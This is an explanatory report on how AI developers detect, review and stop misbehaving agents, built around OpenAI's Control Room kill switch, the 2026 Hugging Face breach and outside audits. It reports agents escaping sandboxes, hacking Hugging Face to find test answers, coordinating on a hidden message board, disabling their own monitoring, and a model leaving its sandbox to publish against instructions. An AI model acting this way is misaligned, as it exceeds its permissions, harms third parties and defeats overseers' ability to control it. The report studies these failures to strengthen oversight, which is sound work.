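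The lower precision is weaker evidence of fatigue than it looks. An analyst who always accepted 80% of true alarms and 20% of false ones would have a precision of 80% in the first group and about 39% in the second, a fall of roughly half with no change in her judgement. The slower work is better evidence of fatigue. The experiment does not confirm Axelsson's expectation that people swamped by false alarms would ignore all of them, but it does not refute it, since months of night shifts may affect people in ways that a short exercise does not.

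Slower reviewing creates a backlog. A reviewer who takes five minutes per alert can handle 12 an hour. If 15 arrive every hour, 24 will be waiting at the end of an eight-hour shift, and a new one will wait two hours unless software moves it to the front. Automated review reduces the number of alerts that reach people. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI's investigating agent can read the earlier transcripts, check what an evaluation was for, and write and run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence. This should clear up many benign alerts, provided the records contain the explanation.

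### The time budget

A response prevents harm only if it finishes before the harm happens:

T_detect + T_review + T_decide + T_stop < T_harm

T_harm is the time from the failure until the harm occurs. The four times on the left are the successive stages of the response, which also starts at the failure. T_review includes any time the alert spends waiting.

Suppose a fraudster opens an account with a forged passport and will start moving stolen money through it three hours later. The bank checks new accounts every 30 minutes. The table gives invented times for a weekday morning and for a Saturday night, when nobody is on duty until nine.

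| Stage | Tuesday, 11:00 | Saturday, 02:00 |
|---|---|---|
| The check flags the account | Up to 30 minutes | Up to 30 minutes |
| The alert waits for a reviewer | 20 minutes | 6 hours 30 minutes |
| The reviewer examines the passport | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| A compliance officer decides | 10 minutes | 1 hour |
| Software freezes the account | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Total | 1 hour 16 minutes | 8 hours 16 minutes |

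On Tuesday the bank has well over an hour and a half to spare, but on Saturday it is more than five hours late. Checking every five minutes would save at most 25 minutes, so the bank would still be late on Saturday. The bank could pay someone to be on call, or let the software freeze a flagged account immediately and have staff review it in the morning. An immediate freeze would cut the total to 31 minutes at any hour. If the bank opens 1,600 accounts a week and the check wrongly flags 1% of them, the freeze would also lock out about 16 honest customers each week, some for a whole weekend.

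Some harms leave almost no time to respond. The bank can't recall a letter that contains another applicant's data, so it has to check the letter before sending it.

Under OpenAI's published targets, stopping a system in its own research could take roughly an hour and a half from the start of a problem, if the monitors recognise the problem and everyone keeps to the targets. This estimate includes up to 30 minutes between checks, which NDTV Profit reports the company is moving towards for its main training runs and its internal use of Codex, its coding agent. It also includes half an hour to raise an alert, another half hour to rule out a false positive, and 35 seconds for the stop itself. The company can detect and review problems much faster than this. In an incident in September 2026, its monitors flagged a training run within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes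 later, according to Business Today.

An hour and a half would have been more than enough time in the July escape. But Meta's agent exposed data for two hours in March, so most of that harm would have happened before the hour and a half was up.

### How OpenAI's Control Room stops a job

The 35 seconds come from OpenAI's *Control Room*, a post of 9 November 2026 about a central system that tracks and stops the use of models in the company's research. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) sets out the sequence:

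1. A researcher starts a job, such as a training experiment. The job's code registers with Control Room and links the job to an approved safety case.
2. Control Room records the job and returns an identifier, the job ID.
3. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends the job ID to an inference engine, the software that runs the model.
4. The engine asks Control Room whether the job may continue, and produces the output only if the answer is yes.
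5. If a person or a monitoring system orders a stop, Control Room marks the job ID as stopped.
6. The next time the engine asks about that job, Control Room refuses permission, and the engine rejects the request.

The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache, which stores recent permissions so that engines don't have to check with Control Room on every request. If an engine reused a permission for 35 seconds, a job sending 50 requests a second would need one check instead of 1,750. But the engine might also keep serving a job that someone had just stopped. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero.

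The delay matters little when people take half an hour to decide, but it matters more when a monitor triggers the stop automatically or many agents share a job. An agent that writes 50 tokens a second could produce another 1,750 tokens, or a few pages of text, in 35 seconds. A thousand such agents could produce 1.75 million.

A job can still act after it stops receiving output from the model, because its code continues to run. For example, a program that an agent has already started may keep copying files. Responders may also need to cut the job's network connection and cancel its credentials, along with any that the agent obtained elsewhere.

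### Why the stop is in shared infrastructure

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains why OpenAI built a way to stop jobs into its inference engines rather than relying on each research team to add a stop button to its own code. Research code is spread across many teams and changes often, so one missing or broken button could leave a job that nobody can stop quickly. All the jobs have to request output from the inference engines, which use a smaller number of uniform code paths. A check in the engines therefore covers every job, including one whose own code is faulty.

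The bank could apply the same idea by sending all its agents' tool calls through one gateway. Its security staff could then block the onboarding agent without knowing how the product team had built it.

This works only if nothing bypasses the shared path. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian-language report, says OpenAI constantly checks for models running outside the system. Control Room does not cover the company's public products, whose infrastructure is more centralised and, according to Raj, already has systems for taking a model out of service.

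### What fail-closed costs

Control Room is fail-closed, so if it breaks down, the engines refuse all requests until it works again. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* notes that this applies to deliberate sabotage as well as ordinary faults. If jobs continued during a breakdown, an attacker or an agent could escape control by disabling Control Room. At the time of the announcement, the fail-closed rule covered research on frontier models, and The Insider reported that OpenAI would extend it to the rest within days.

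The drawback is that one fault can halt everything. If Control Room worked 99.9% of the time, it would be down for nearly nine hours a year, and all the research that depends on it would stop during that time. It would also be an obvious target for an attacker who only wanted to cause disruption.

An earlier failure at OpenAI shows how a fault in shared infrastructure can spread, although it did not involve a fail-closed control. OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* describes a faulty code change made in July 2025 to a cluster that mainly managed low-priority work. The cluster also managed some live services, so the change disrupted one model for about 20 minutes and ChatGPT's search function for about 35.

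Research can usually tolerate an interruption of that length, but a deployer has to consider the people who depend on the system. The bank can reasonably stop opening accounts when its sanctions check fails, since applicants can wait until the afternoon, though it still needs some employees who know how to open an account by hand. If an agent relays urgent messages between hospital wards, stopping it could cause harm, and the hospital would need staff ready to take over.

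The evidence that Control Room works comes from OpenAI. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the company has published no independent test results and no figures on how often it has stopped jobs or how many of those stops followed false alerts. The design is sound for a job that keeps requesting output through the normal engines, but it is harder to judge against a system that tries to avoid being stopped. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. OpenAI could partly answer this by inviting outsiders to order stops at unannounced times, both with Control Room working normally and with parts of it switched off, and publishing how long each stop took.

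## How the laboratories' controls changed after incidents

Control Room was one of the later controls that OpenAI added in 2026 after its models behaved in ways it did not expect. OpenAI has described several of these episodes in detail, including what surprised it, which gap it found and what it changed. Most of the evidence comes from the company itself.

### Screening applications, 2020 to 2022

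When OpenAI began to offer access to its language model GPT-3 in June 2020, it relied heavily on deciding in advance who could use the model and for what. Developers joined a waiting list, and OpenAI reviewed each application before it went live. Reviewers considered how open-ended and risky the application was, who would use it and how its developer planned to handle misuse. An approval covered only the use that the developer had described, so OpenAI still had to monitor what people did afterwards.

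In March 2022, OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* reported that the company had stopped hundreds of attempts to misuse GPT-3. OpenAI had designed its rules and detection tools mainly for dangers that researchers had predicted, such as political disinformation. The real cases also included spam for dubious medical products and racist role-play, which OpenAI's risk assessments had emphasized less. The company then adapted its detection to the misuse it was finding.

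### Monitoring internal coding agents, March 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it was also monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding-agent traffic for misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the company intends. The monitoring model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, read all of an agent's inputs and actions, including its reasoning, and people reviewed the more serious cases within 30 minutes. Most of the unmonitored 0.1% came from custom or local setups.

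The system had been running for five months and had covered tens of millions of sessions, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. No real session reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserved for behaviour such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 sessions triggered moderate alerts, many of them during OpenAI's own deliberate tests. The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported separately. That is encouraging, but it is a fairly weak test, because the monitor is most needed for behaviour that employees don't notice.

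If OpenAI ran 20 million coding sessions, the missing 0.1% would be 20,000 sessions. The more serious gap turned out to be in non-coding work, which the percentage did not include.

### A model that kept trying

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI gave a small number of employees access to a model designed to work by itself for very long periods. The model had just disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, and it was much more persistent than earlier models when it met an obstacle. OpenAI describes a case in which a user told it to post its results only on Slack, the messaging service the company uses. The instructions for the benchmark it was working on were to publish on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model left its sandbox to publish there, whereas earlier models had given up at this point.

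OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method. Six later record entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which an outside company was testing on the same benchmark. The episode did no obvious damage, but it shows that pausing a model can't undo what it has already published.

OpenAI's controls had mostly judged one action at a time, so they could miss harm that built up over many steps. OpenAI paused access and added a monitor that follows whole sessions. It had also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, so it trained the new model to retain them. Employees could also see more clearly what the model was doing and when the monitor had intervened.

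OpenAI then restored limited access. When it published its account on 20 July, the model had been back in use for several weeks, and the company had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. The first version of the monitor was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI was still adjusting it to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

The replay that OpenAI used to support this decision was small, and a replayed session does not always reproduce the model's original actions, because the model's output is partly random and the reconstructed setting is imperfect. If a replay raises no alert, the model may only have behaved better that time. OpenAI judged every action that the safeguards missed to be of low severity, but in one of them the model tried to stop every process it had permission to stop on a machine. The harm was small partly because the command happened to time out.

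### The Hugging Face incident

On the day that account appeared, OpenAI's security staff were discovering a much larger failure. Agents taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, had left their sandbox, reached the internet and then broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, apparently to find answers to the test. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI, as a customer, had asked it whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

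OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company's chain-of-thought monitors did not run on these hacking tests. OpenAI had been monitoring many of its frontier training runs and most of its internal coding. It says it considered these the highest-risk uses because they could combine advanced abilities with access to tools and sensitive systems. The hacking tests had the same combination.

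OpenAI ran the tests with reduced safeguards because a filter that blocks hacking requests would hide how well a model can hack. This is a good reason to turn off safeguards that block a model's actions, but not monitors that only send alerts, because they do not lower the model's score. The bank could make the same mistake if it monitored its live onboarding agent closely but let staff test an unmonitored copy connected to the same systems.

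OpenAI's ordinary security tools did raise alarms. The table follows the dates in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

| Date | What staff learned | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent use an improvised message board and saw cases of forbidden internet access | No wider response followed |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious scanning in the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and to the message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
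| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of a shared service | Staff took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity involving internal credentials | Staff stopped the ExploitGym runs and connected them to the Hugging Face breach the next day |

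The agents regained internet access on 8 July, a day after the evaluations resumed, and first obtained secrets from Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. The alert that stopped them concerned OpenAI's own network and came 11 days after they regained access.

In June, the tool flagged the activity and responders correctly traced its source, but they let the run continue. A more accurate detector would not have changed that decision. In July, staff treated the problem largely as a break-in to repair. The leaders in charge of the response did not know about the message board or understand why communication between the agents mattered, so the same kind of test restarted on the rebuilt service.

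The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees emailed top executives with their security concerns months before the incident. The executives told them that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that models could be released on time. California sued OpenAI in November, and Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the attorney general's office as calling the attack "entirely foreseeable". That is an allegation, and OpenAI's decision to run the tests without its monitors does not settle the legal question.

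The evidence about the missed warnings comes mainly from OpenAI and advisers it hired. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the outside researchers who reviewed the incident to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. The warnings in May, June and early July came before that.

### What the old records revealed

After the incident, OpenAI used improved monitors to search millions of stored records from training and tests. In a training run that contributed to the research model, agents had probed systems outside their tasks more and more often. Training had rewarded some of this probing because it helped the agents get high scores. The records held this evidence before July, so regular searches for such probing might have revealed the trend during the run.

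The test's unsolved tasks were also a useful warning sign. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of these may have been impossible. The 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a task that one had solved. Agents that could do more reasoning on a task were also more likely to use the message board.

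This suggests an easy way to choose which sessions to monitor more closely. A developer can flag agents that have spent a long time on a task no model has solved before, even without knowing what the agents might try. The bank could similarly flag applications on which its agent has made far more attempts than usual. But OpenAI noticed the connection only afterwards, so it may be weaker in other incidents.

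In a test that OpenAI built after the incident, a model's tendency to attack infrastructure outside its task could fall by a factor of more than 100 when it ran with the instructions and surrounding software of a public product. The ExploitGym agents had neither, so OpenAI had been running its model with fewer restraints than the version its customers used. The agents also ran without the monitors that OpenAI used on its own coding agents.

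### The August changes

OpenAI first paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited way to execute code and reviewed the other work case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

OpenAI's new rules closed the coverage gap by requiring monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. For Astra, which OpenAI suspected had critical cyber abilities, the rules required monitoring of all tool use, including in ordinary research.

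The Sol threshold was fitted closely to the incident, in which Sol took part and a research model of comparable scale did most of the damage. A rule like this prevents a repeat but may miss a less capable model that causes trouble in an unfamiliar way. By late October, OpenAI had extended monitoring to most work by models it considers more capable than the older GPT-5.5 Thinking.

OpenAI also changed who decides what happens after an alert. Its plan includes rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams respond, who may pause a run and who may approve its return. In June, the on-call staff were able to leave the evaluation running because they saw no need to stop it. The new half-hour rule for severe alerts addresses that mistake more directly than any improvement in detection would, because staff now need evidence that the alert is false in order to continue.

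A rule still depends on someone answering the page, so OpenAI began work on software that would end an evaluation if the people on call did not respond. It also began developing a way to halt all evaluations of a given type at once. In July, responders had needed days to shut down the affected family of models. They found one remaining version on 29 July, six days after staff had reported that all work involving that family had stopped. An up-to-date list of running models would have been as useful to them as a faster way to shut models down.

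### The September incident and training without live internet

On 20 September, one of OpenAI's frontier models reached the live internet during training because of a configuration mistake. Monitors flagged the connection within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. The Tribune reports that OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days, until 1 October.

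This is the best public evidence that the August changes helped. The monitors detected a real escape during ordinary operation, and a person was available to respond. In July, 11 days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the alert that stopped them. But one success is weak evidence that the monitors are reliable, since a monitor that caught only half of all escapes would have had a 50% chance of catching this one. The 18 minutes also exclude the time needed to decide what to do and stop the run.

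The incident also showed that the new network barriers could fail, and that the monitors could catch an escape when they did.

On 23 October, OpenAI announced that it would train its frontier models without live internet access, using stored copies of web pages and simulated websites instead. The decision followed an accident. Inshe TV's *OpenAI більше не навчатиме свої ШІ-моделі на відкритому інтернеті* (2026), a Ukrainian report that relays TechCrunch, says that OpenAI had also set groups of agents to try to escape from their sandboxes, and that the several weaknesses they found helped persuade the company.

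Cutting models off from the internet completely drew serious objections. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said that separating data centres from it would impose enormous costs, and he was unsure that the safety benefit would justify them if one company did it alone. A security engineer at OpenAI pointed out that training runs need many outside tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers constantly create and change training environments. Stored web pages are a compromise, since a model can practise research on them without affecting a real website. It is not yet clear whether models learn as well this way as on the open web.

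### Wider coverage in October

On 29 October, OpenAI described a much wider monitoring system. It covered every reinforcement learning run and evaluation involving models at least as capable as Astra, all internal use of Codex, and some outside customers' use. OpenAI said that by 18 November the system covered all internal deployments in which models use tools.

For the main training runs and internal Codex use, the system skips the low-compute probes and sends activity directly to the model that reviews conversations. NDTV Profit reports that this model checks an agent after every turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to free up space. An agent could therefore work for three hours unchecked if it reached neither point, which helps explain why OpenAI wants checks at least every 30 minutes.

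According to Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*, OpenAI also disclosed in October that agents had weakened its monitoring during ordinary software work. The company said it was making the monitors harder to disable.

### How much the replay proves

When OpenAI replayed the July records, an alert came about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the actual breach. In August, the company had claimed a margin of more than a day.

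The result shows that the monitors can recognise this behaviour in real records, and that running them on the evaluations would probably have given responders a useful warning. It is weaker evidence of how well they would detect the next incident, because OpenAI had improved them with this one in mind. OpenAI also did the reconstruction itself, and Diario TI points out that the company has published no independent validation of it.

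A replay of one harmful episode also can't measure false alarms. A monitor that flagged every session would have passed the test and given an earlier warning. To judge the result, outsiders would need to know how many alerts the same settings produced during a month of harmless evaluations.

OpenAI says the warning would have given responders enough time to interrupt the agents, but responders also had time after the alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach.

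Better coverage might have given OpenAI a margin of more than 30 hours. Agents first obtained forbidden internet access on 26 May, more than six weeks before the breach. If the monitors had covered all the training runs then and staff had acted on the alerts, OpenAI might have dealt with the behaviour before the July evaluations began.

A stronger test would use incidents that the monitoring team had not studied. Another developer could supply records of its own failures, mixed with harmless sessions, and compare the alerts with its findings. That developer would have to remove confidential data first, and the two companies' agents might behave differently. The result would still be much more informative than replaying the July records again.

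### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that it had detected a spying campaign in which attackers used its coding agent against about 30 organisations. The company spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign, closing accounts and warning victims, then expanded its detection and improved its classifiers. Anthropic was already monitoring customers, so the main task was to recognise a new kind of misuse.

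In the summer of 2026, Anthropic disclosed failures similar to OpenAI's. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that, after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic said it had found evidence of its own models breaching real systems during evaluations. The breaches affected three companies, according to Infosecurity Magazine. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* notes that Meta has disclosed similar cases. Test environments were therefore a weak point at several developers, and companies can use one another's incidents to decide where to look in their own records.

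Google DeepMind set out some monitoring plans in advance in the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. The framework proposes automatic monitoring, for example of a model's chain of thought, once the model's ability to understand its situation and get around basic oversight reaches a set level. For models that could undermine human control despite such monitoring, the company was still researching what else to do.

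Setting a threshold in advance lets a laboratory add the control before an accident happens. However, Google DeepMind has to notice that a model has reached the threshold and make sure that the monitoring covers every place where the model runs. OpenAI also had capability thresholds before July 2026, but its monitoring failed because it did not cover the evaluations, including those it used to measure dangerous capabilities.

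These accounts do not show which developer is safest. They cover different kinds of failure, and a company that publishes a detailed report can look worse than one that says little. An incident also tests only the controls relevant to it.

### Coverage, detection and disclosure

OpenAI's history suggests that gaps in coverage mattered at least as much as detection quality. If a monitor covers half of all risky activity and detects 90% of the failures it covers, it catches 45% of failures overall. Perfect detection would raise that to only 50%, while extending the same monitor to 95% of the activity would raise it to about 86%.

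The laboratories added most of the controls after an incident, but some of the surprises were easier to avoid than others. OpenAI could hardly have listed every way its first very persistent model would misbehave, and a limited release was a sensible way to find out. The methods the agents used in July were also new. But OpenAI could have learned before any agent escaped that its monitors did not run on the hacking tests, by comparing a list of where its models ran with a list of where it monitored them. The bank can make the same comparison in an afternoon, and should include test copies, contractors' tools and agents started by other agents.

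Conclusions from these cases are limited by a selection problem, because the public learns only about failures that someone both detected and disclosed. The expected number of publicly known failures is:

K = N × c × d × s

Suppose a developer's models fail 40 times a year. If 25% of the failures occur where someone is monitoring, the monitoring detects 50% of those, and the developer discloses 40% of the detected failures, the public would hear about two. If the three shares rose to 90%, 80% and 70%, the public would hear about 20, even though the models had failed no more often. The many disclosures of 2026 may therefore partly reflect better monitoring and more openness.

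Other organisations can also bring failures to light. Hugging Face disclosed the July breach before OpenAI had discovered its own part in it. Other failures take months to emerge. CNews' *Создан «стоп-кран» для ChatGPT на случай его выхода из-под контроля* (2026), a Russian article about Control Room, mentions that OpenAI's agents took over a German website for programmers in the spring of 2026, an incident that became public only in September.

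OpenAI acknowledges that its monitors may miss misbehaviour, that rare failures may take a long time to appear, and that its researchers use models differently from other people. Incident reports would be easier to compare if developers also published how many sessions they ran, what share of each type of work they monitored, and how many incidents they first heard about from someone else.

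## Checks by outsiders

Most of the public evidence about OpenAI's monitoring comes from OpenAI, which also chose the period that outside researchers examined after the Hugging Face incident. Outsiders can make this kind of evidence more convincing, but how much depends on what the company lets them see, what standard they apply and who controls what they publish.

### What an outsider can examine

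At the bank, an outside examiner could look at the onboarding agent's behaviour, its logs, the monitoring system, or the decisions of the managers in charge:

| Object | Question at the bank | Access the examiner needs |
|---|---|---|
| Model behaviour | Does the agent treat otherwise identical applications differently if the applicant has two surnames? | A way to submit test applications; for deeper tests, the model's weights |
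| Logs | Did it wrongly reject real applicants with two surnames? | Full traces, including the documents it read |
| Monitoring system | Would the bank have noticed? | The monitors' code and thresholds, past alerts, and permission to stage failures |
| Decisions | What did managers do the last time someone raised this problem? | Internal documents and messages, and private interviews with staff |

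The bank can't grant all of this itself, because the developer normally keeps the weights.

An examiner with query access, or black-box access, can only send inputs to a system and read its outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points out that audits of leading models had relied mainly on this kind of access. An examiner who gets no harmful answers in 10,000 attempts may have missed the inputs that would produce them. If she does get a harmful answer, she still knows little about what caused it.

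With the weights, an examiner can calculate which small changes to an input would push the model most strongly towards a harmful answer, which is much more efficient than guessing. She can also train the model a little further to see whether an ability it seems to have lost quickly returns. Casper and colleagues also recommend "outside-the-box" access to material such as training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results, which can help her decide where to look. The exercise that Rao and colleagues cite supports this, since the team without samples of the training data failed to find the model's hidden objective.

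Developers worry that deeper access could lead to leaks. Casper and colleagues reply that technical, physical and legal safeguards can reduce this risk, for example by having auditors work on the company's premises. They also want auditors to disclose what access they had, because a report of no serious problems means little without that information.

The case against relying on query access has become stronger since 2024. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol did substantial reasoning about its test environment. METR warned that further training might only make models better at evading the monitoring system. In its view, an ordinary test before release can't rule this out, because doing so requires deep access to internal systems. Query access also reveals less about agents' reasoning than it once did. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues note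 in an introduction to their paper *Emerging Trends in AI Agent Evaluation* that frontier laboratories now release summaries of a model's chain of thought instead of the raw text.

Some chosen examiners, however, now get much more access. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an older post, describes METR's early work with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots. For a 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR received unredacted internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and described how it used and monitored AI internally. METR could therefore examine parts of the companies as well as their models, but it still depended heavily on what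 the companies told it.

Examiners also need enough time to use their access. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, the nonprofit SecureBio says OpenAI agreed to give it five business days to evaluate Astra before release but gave it four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluation conditions, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

Some evaluators propose a secure enclave, a protected computing environment in which an examiner can run agreed analyses without taking the underlying data away. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which audited Google DeepMind, considers this a compromise between sharing everything and sharing nothing. An enclave works well for questions the examiner can specify in advance, but it is less useful for finding out what else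 she should have asked, which often takes a conversation with an engineer.

### What an auditor can conclude without agreed criteria

Suppose an auditor checks 200 of the agent's rejections against the bank's written policy and finds that 24 of them, or 12%, break it. If the bank has set a limit of 5%, she can report that the agent failed. If the bank had neither a policy nor a limit, she could say only that she would have decided 24 cases differently.

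There is no agreed minimum detection rate for AI monitors. If an auditor stages 30 failures and the monitor catches 24, she can report a detection rate of 80% but not whether that is good enough. Even if the monitor caught all 30, she could conclude with 95% confidence only that it would miss fewer than about one in ten failures of the same kind.

She can still do useful work, for instance by reporting the facts without an overall verdict, which accountants call an agreed-upon procedures engagement. She could state how many failures she staged, how she chose them and which ones the monitor missed, then leave readers to judge. Findings can be useful even though no standard sets a pass mark. For example, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks for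 any very long-term goal.

An auditor can also hold a company to its own promises, but a company can keep a promise that covers too little. In June 2026, an auditor might have confirmed that OpenAI monitored nearly all its internal coding agents and still missed the gap in the hacking tests. The auditor should therefore also report what the promise leaves out.

Outsiders can also check whether a company's evidence supports its conclusions, as METR has done with Anthropic's risk reports. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement, but METR has seen evidence that they haven't.

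Deployers need to check what an outside report covers. METR's summary of its assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 covers the model's ability to speed up AI research and explicitly excludes its alignment, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. If the bank built its agent on that model, it could not use the summary as evidence that the agent will stay within its permissions.

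### The METR and Redwood pilot at OpenAI

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood tried a much deeper kind of review at OpenAI. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each organisation sent one researcher, and OpenAI gave them access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. The researchers worked on company devices that never left the premises, and OpenAI employees accompanied them on site.

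METR and Redwood reviewed OpenAI's internal system for monitoring misalignment and found flaws in it. OpenAI says it has patched these flaws in its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. The summary came out on 22 October. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, the reviewers could not disclose the redactions on their own. They said they expected more transparency in future. According to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, they explained that the pilot was never meant to make the monitoring system fully transparent to the public.

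The two reviewers had at most 32 working days between them and still found problems for OpenAI to fix, which is good evidence that a small outside team with access to the code can help a developer. The review was much less useful to the public, because readers of the summary can't tell how serious the omitted findings were or whether the fixes worked.

A similar exercise would be more informative, without publishing any weakness, if the reviewers returned to re-test the repairs and the summary stated how many problems they found at each level of severity and how many remained. Repeat visits would also help because monitoring systems change quickly. The pilot covered OpenAI's system as it stood on or before 21 July, and the company was already expanding that system during the review.

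METR and Redwood also investigated the Hugging Face incident that summer, with less time on site. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* says they planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They noticed gaps in the transcripts and received a more complete set only on the last visit. An examiner can easily miss such gaps if she has no independent list of the records that should exist. The numbered events and hash chains that help a company check its own logs would also help her.

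There were also so many records that the investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described in their report as significantly worse than that of human researchers. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes one investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, as saying that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Here too, people should check a random sample of what the AI dismissed.

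### Embedded evaluators and the fear of leaks

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee, and can follow a model through training instead of testing the finished product for a few days. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised such access on 12 September 2026, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon made a similar pledge.

Six days later, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes testing models and their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluations. It also acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way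 to fund them. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments.

According to Reuters, Anthropic and OpenAI worry that evaluators' staff could take secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time.

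The concern about leaks is reasonable, since an evaluator can remember a training method even if her laptop never leaves the building. Evaluators' own computers are also a risk. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, although it believes the attackers got no sensitive information.

These protections would make some evaluations worse, however. An engineer who thinks his manager ignored a warning may not say so with a company observer in the room. A ban on working at two laboratories at once would also make evaluators harder to find, because only a few dozen organisations worldwide do this kind of evaluation, by one estimate NPR reports. It would be better to limit the ban to individuals who saw the most sensitive material, and to let evaluators interview staff in private.

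### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out its four layers of oversight:

1. Companies monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure the models do not break into other systems.
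2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the same mechanisms function as intended.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Under the third layer, companies commit to having an outside auditor examine their monitoring, which goes further than an outside test of a model. But if the standard is whether the mechanisms function "as intended", a company can make the audit easy to pass by setting low goals for them.

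The accord does not name a common auditor or prescribe a method. The companies are supposed to meet regularly to develop standards, so they will probably have a strong influence over the criteria that auditors later apply to them.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations. The company said the work supports its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The table gives each assessor's task and main limits, based mostly on the terms that the commentator thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

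| Assessor | Task | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI pre-approves the staff they may speak with |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run; a broader study of monitors still needs an agreed scope |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models that only OpenAI uses |
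| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

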